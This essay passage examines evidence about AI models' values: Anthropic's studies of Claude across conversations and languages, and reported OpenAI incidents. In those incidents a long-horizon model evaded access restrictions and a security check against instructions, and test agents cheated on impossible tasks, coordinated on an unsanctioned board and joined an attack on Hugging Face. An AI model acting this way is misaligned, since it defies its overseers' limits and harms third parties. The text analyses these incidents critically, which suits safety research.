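Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 per cent of all conversations. These are more informative, because Claude wasn't simply adopting the user's aims. In most of them, the user was trying to get harmful or unethical content, and Claude was more likely to state its ethical principles openly. This is good evidence that preventing harm has some influence on its responses. To learn whether that influence is equally strong in every context, we would also need to know how often Claude went along with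 equally harmful requests in each one.

Human reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations and accepted those for Claude in 79 of them (98.8 per cent). However, the reviewers judged existing labels instead of choosing their own, and the study didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed. Their approval suggests that the labels describe the conversations well, but it doesn't show what the model's values are.

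### Warmer in Hindi

Anthropic published a follow-up in July 2026 on how Claude's expressed values differ between models and languages. According to the technology news site The Decoder, it covered 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May and controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the user's values. The Indian Express' *Claude is warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in English* reports that the conversations involved three Claude models and 20 languages. Responses in Hindi and Arabic expressed more warmth, while those in English and Russian emphasized accuracy and precision more.

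This is closer to a test of context-bound values than the 2025 study, because the language a business plan is written in doesn't justify a kinder judgment of it. But people who use different languages may phrase similar requests differently, and the controls can't remove all of those differences. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or that training for consistent values works better in languages with more data. Only the second explanation implies that training has tied Claude's values to a context. Researchers could test between the two by giving Claude the same requests in every language and checking whether its advice changes as well as its tone.

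The analysis summarised the values on four scales, such as warmth versus rigour, which captured about 15 per cent of the variation left after the controls. That figure measures how well the scales summarise the values, not how much language matters. One of the three models studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also assigned the labels.

Outsiders have little data to check such results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude's use and Anthropic collected the data. Anthropic concedes that when developers analyze their own data, they often answer their own questions, and that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use.

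One of those collections, WildChat, consists of conversations with ChatGPT. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) searched 10,000 opening requests from WildChat for conflicts between values. It considered only requests for advice, because people asking for advice often state their competing priorities, and found 92 such requests. This count understates how often values conflict, since conflicts also arise in other tasks and later in conversations. Still, it suggests that clear trade-offs are a small part of ordinary chat, so a model could have context-dependent values that rarely show.

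### Long tasks inside OpenAI

Longer tasks give a model more chances to put its goal ahead of its instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It was working on a public benchmark whose results were meant to be posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way round the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on GitHub.

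In another case, a security check blocked the model from recovering other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model evaded the check and said openly that it was doing so. OpenAI says its pre-deployment tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and restored limited access after further training, with closer monitoring.

The incidents resemble the gap between chat and agentic behaviour in controlled training, but they don't show that the model's values changed on long tasks. In the GitHub case, the model had conflicting instructions. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. Forgetting doesn't explain the second case well, since the model had just run into the security check and wrote that it was avoiding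 it.

Even with no change in the model's values or memory, longer tasks would produce more violations. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an instruction at each step, the chance of at least one violation is about 1 per cent in a ten-step test and about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰) over 2,000 steps. Violations also depend on capability. OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on posting to GitHub because they were less persistent and found no way out, so they may have been just as willing to ignore the Slack instruction.

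OpenAI doesn't say how many long runs went well, so we can't work out how often the model misbehaved. Staff are also more likely to notice a public post than a minor shortcut in a long log, and OpenAI chose which incidents to publish. The incidents are credible because a company has little reason to invent failures of its own model. OpenAI's statement that it has seen no serious circumvention since restoring access is harder for outsiders to assess.

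### Who joined the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

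The agents ran two different models, so differences in training could partly explain why some joined and others didn't. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran an internal research model, and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The main set of transcripts from the board covers 1,074 agents running the research model and 122 running Sol. These rough figures imply that about 62 per cent of the agents running the research model joined, compared with about 29 per cent of those running Sol.

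Training may account for part of that gap, though the two groups may also have been active at different times. But about 400 of the roughly 500 agents that stayed out ran the same model as nearly all the attackers, so circumstances or chance must explain why those 400 stayed out.

Timing was probably the most important circumstance. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it, over 90 per cent joined, some perhaps only briefly. That leaves at most 220 attackers among the other 670 or so agents, many of which had probably finished before the attack or started too late to join. So most of the 500 agents that stayed out had not refused to take part.

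The assigned tasks also mattered, because the agents that looked for a way to cheat, and so found the board, usually had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6 per cent of those in the test. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes agents that had mostly been trying to cheat already, and isn't an estimate of how often the model would attack a company in other circumstances.

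The agents also influenced one another, so 700 agents joining is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. Hundreds switched to the attack after one agent found a way in and another confirmed that it worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In Milgram's experiments, only 10 per cent of participants continued to the end after two fellow teachers refused. Nobody ran a version of the OpenAI test in which other agents refused, so we can't tell how much the agents influenced one another.

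At least one agent declined to take part, reasoning that the activity was malicious. Chance may have contributed, because a model's output is partly random. When OpenAI replayed its earlier incidents, the model didn't always take the same action, though imperfect reconstructions may also have contributed to this.

Some agents distinguished between methods of attack. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and consulted the board. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied. The objecting agent was apparently the one that had first found a way into Hugging Face's systems. Concern about misconduct seems to have influenced it much more when the target was a person than when it was a computer system. This could reflect a context-bound value, or a single consistent rule that manipulating people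 is worse than breaking into computers.

METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted requests from the board. If so, the effects of reinforcement spread from approved to unapproved teamwork instead of staying tied to the original context. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations of such incidents to determine whether specific reinforcement learning runs caused them.

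OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had published earlier, and METR took no payment. There were so many records that the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They warned that its summaries might be too charitable to the agents. OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident, so the investigators couldn't make the most useful comparison, which was to put copies of it in the same situation but with tasks they could complete, or with peers that refused to attack.
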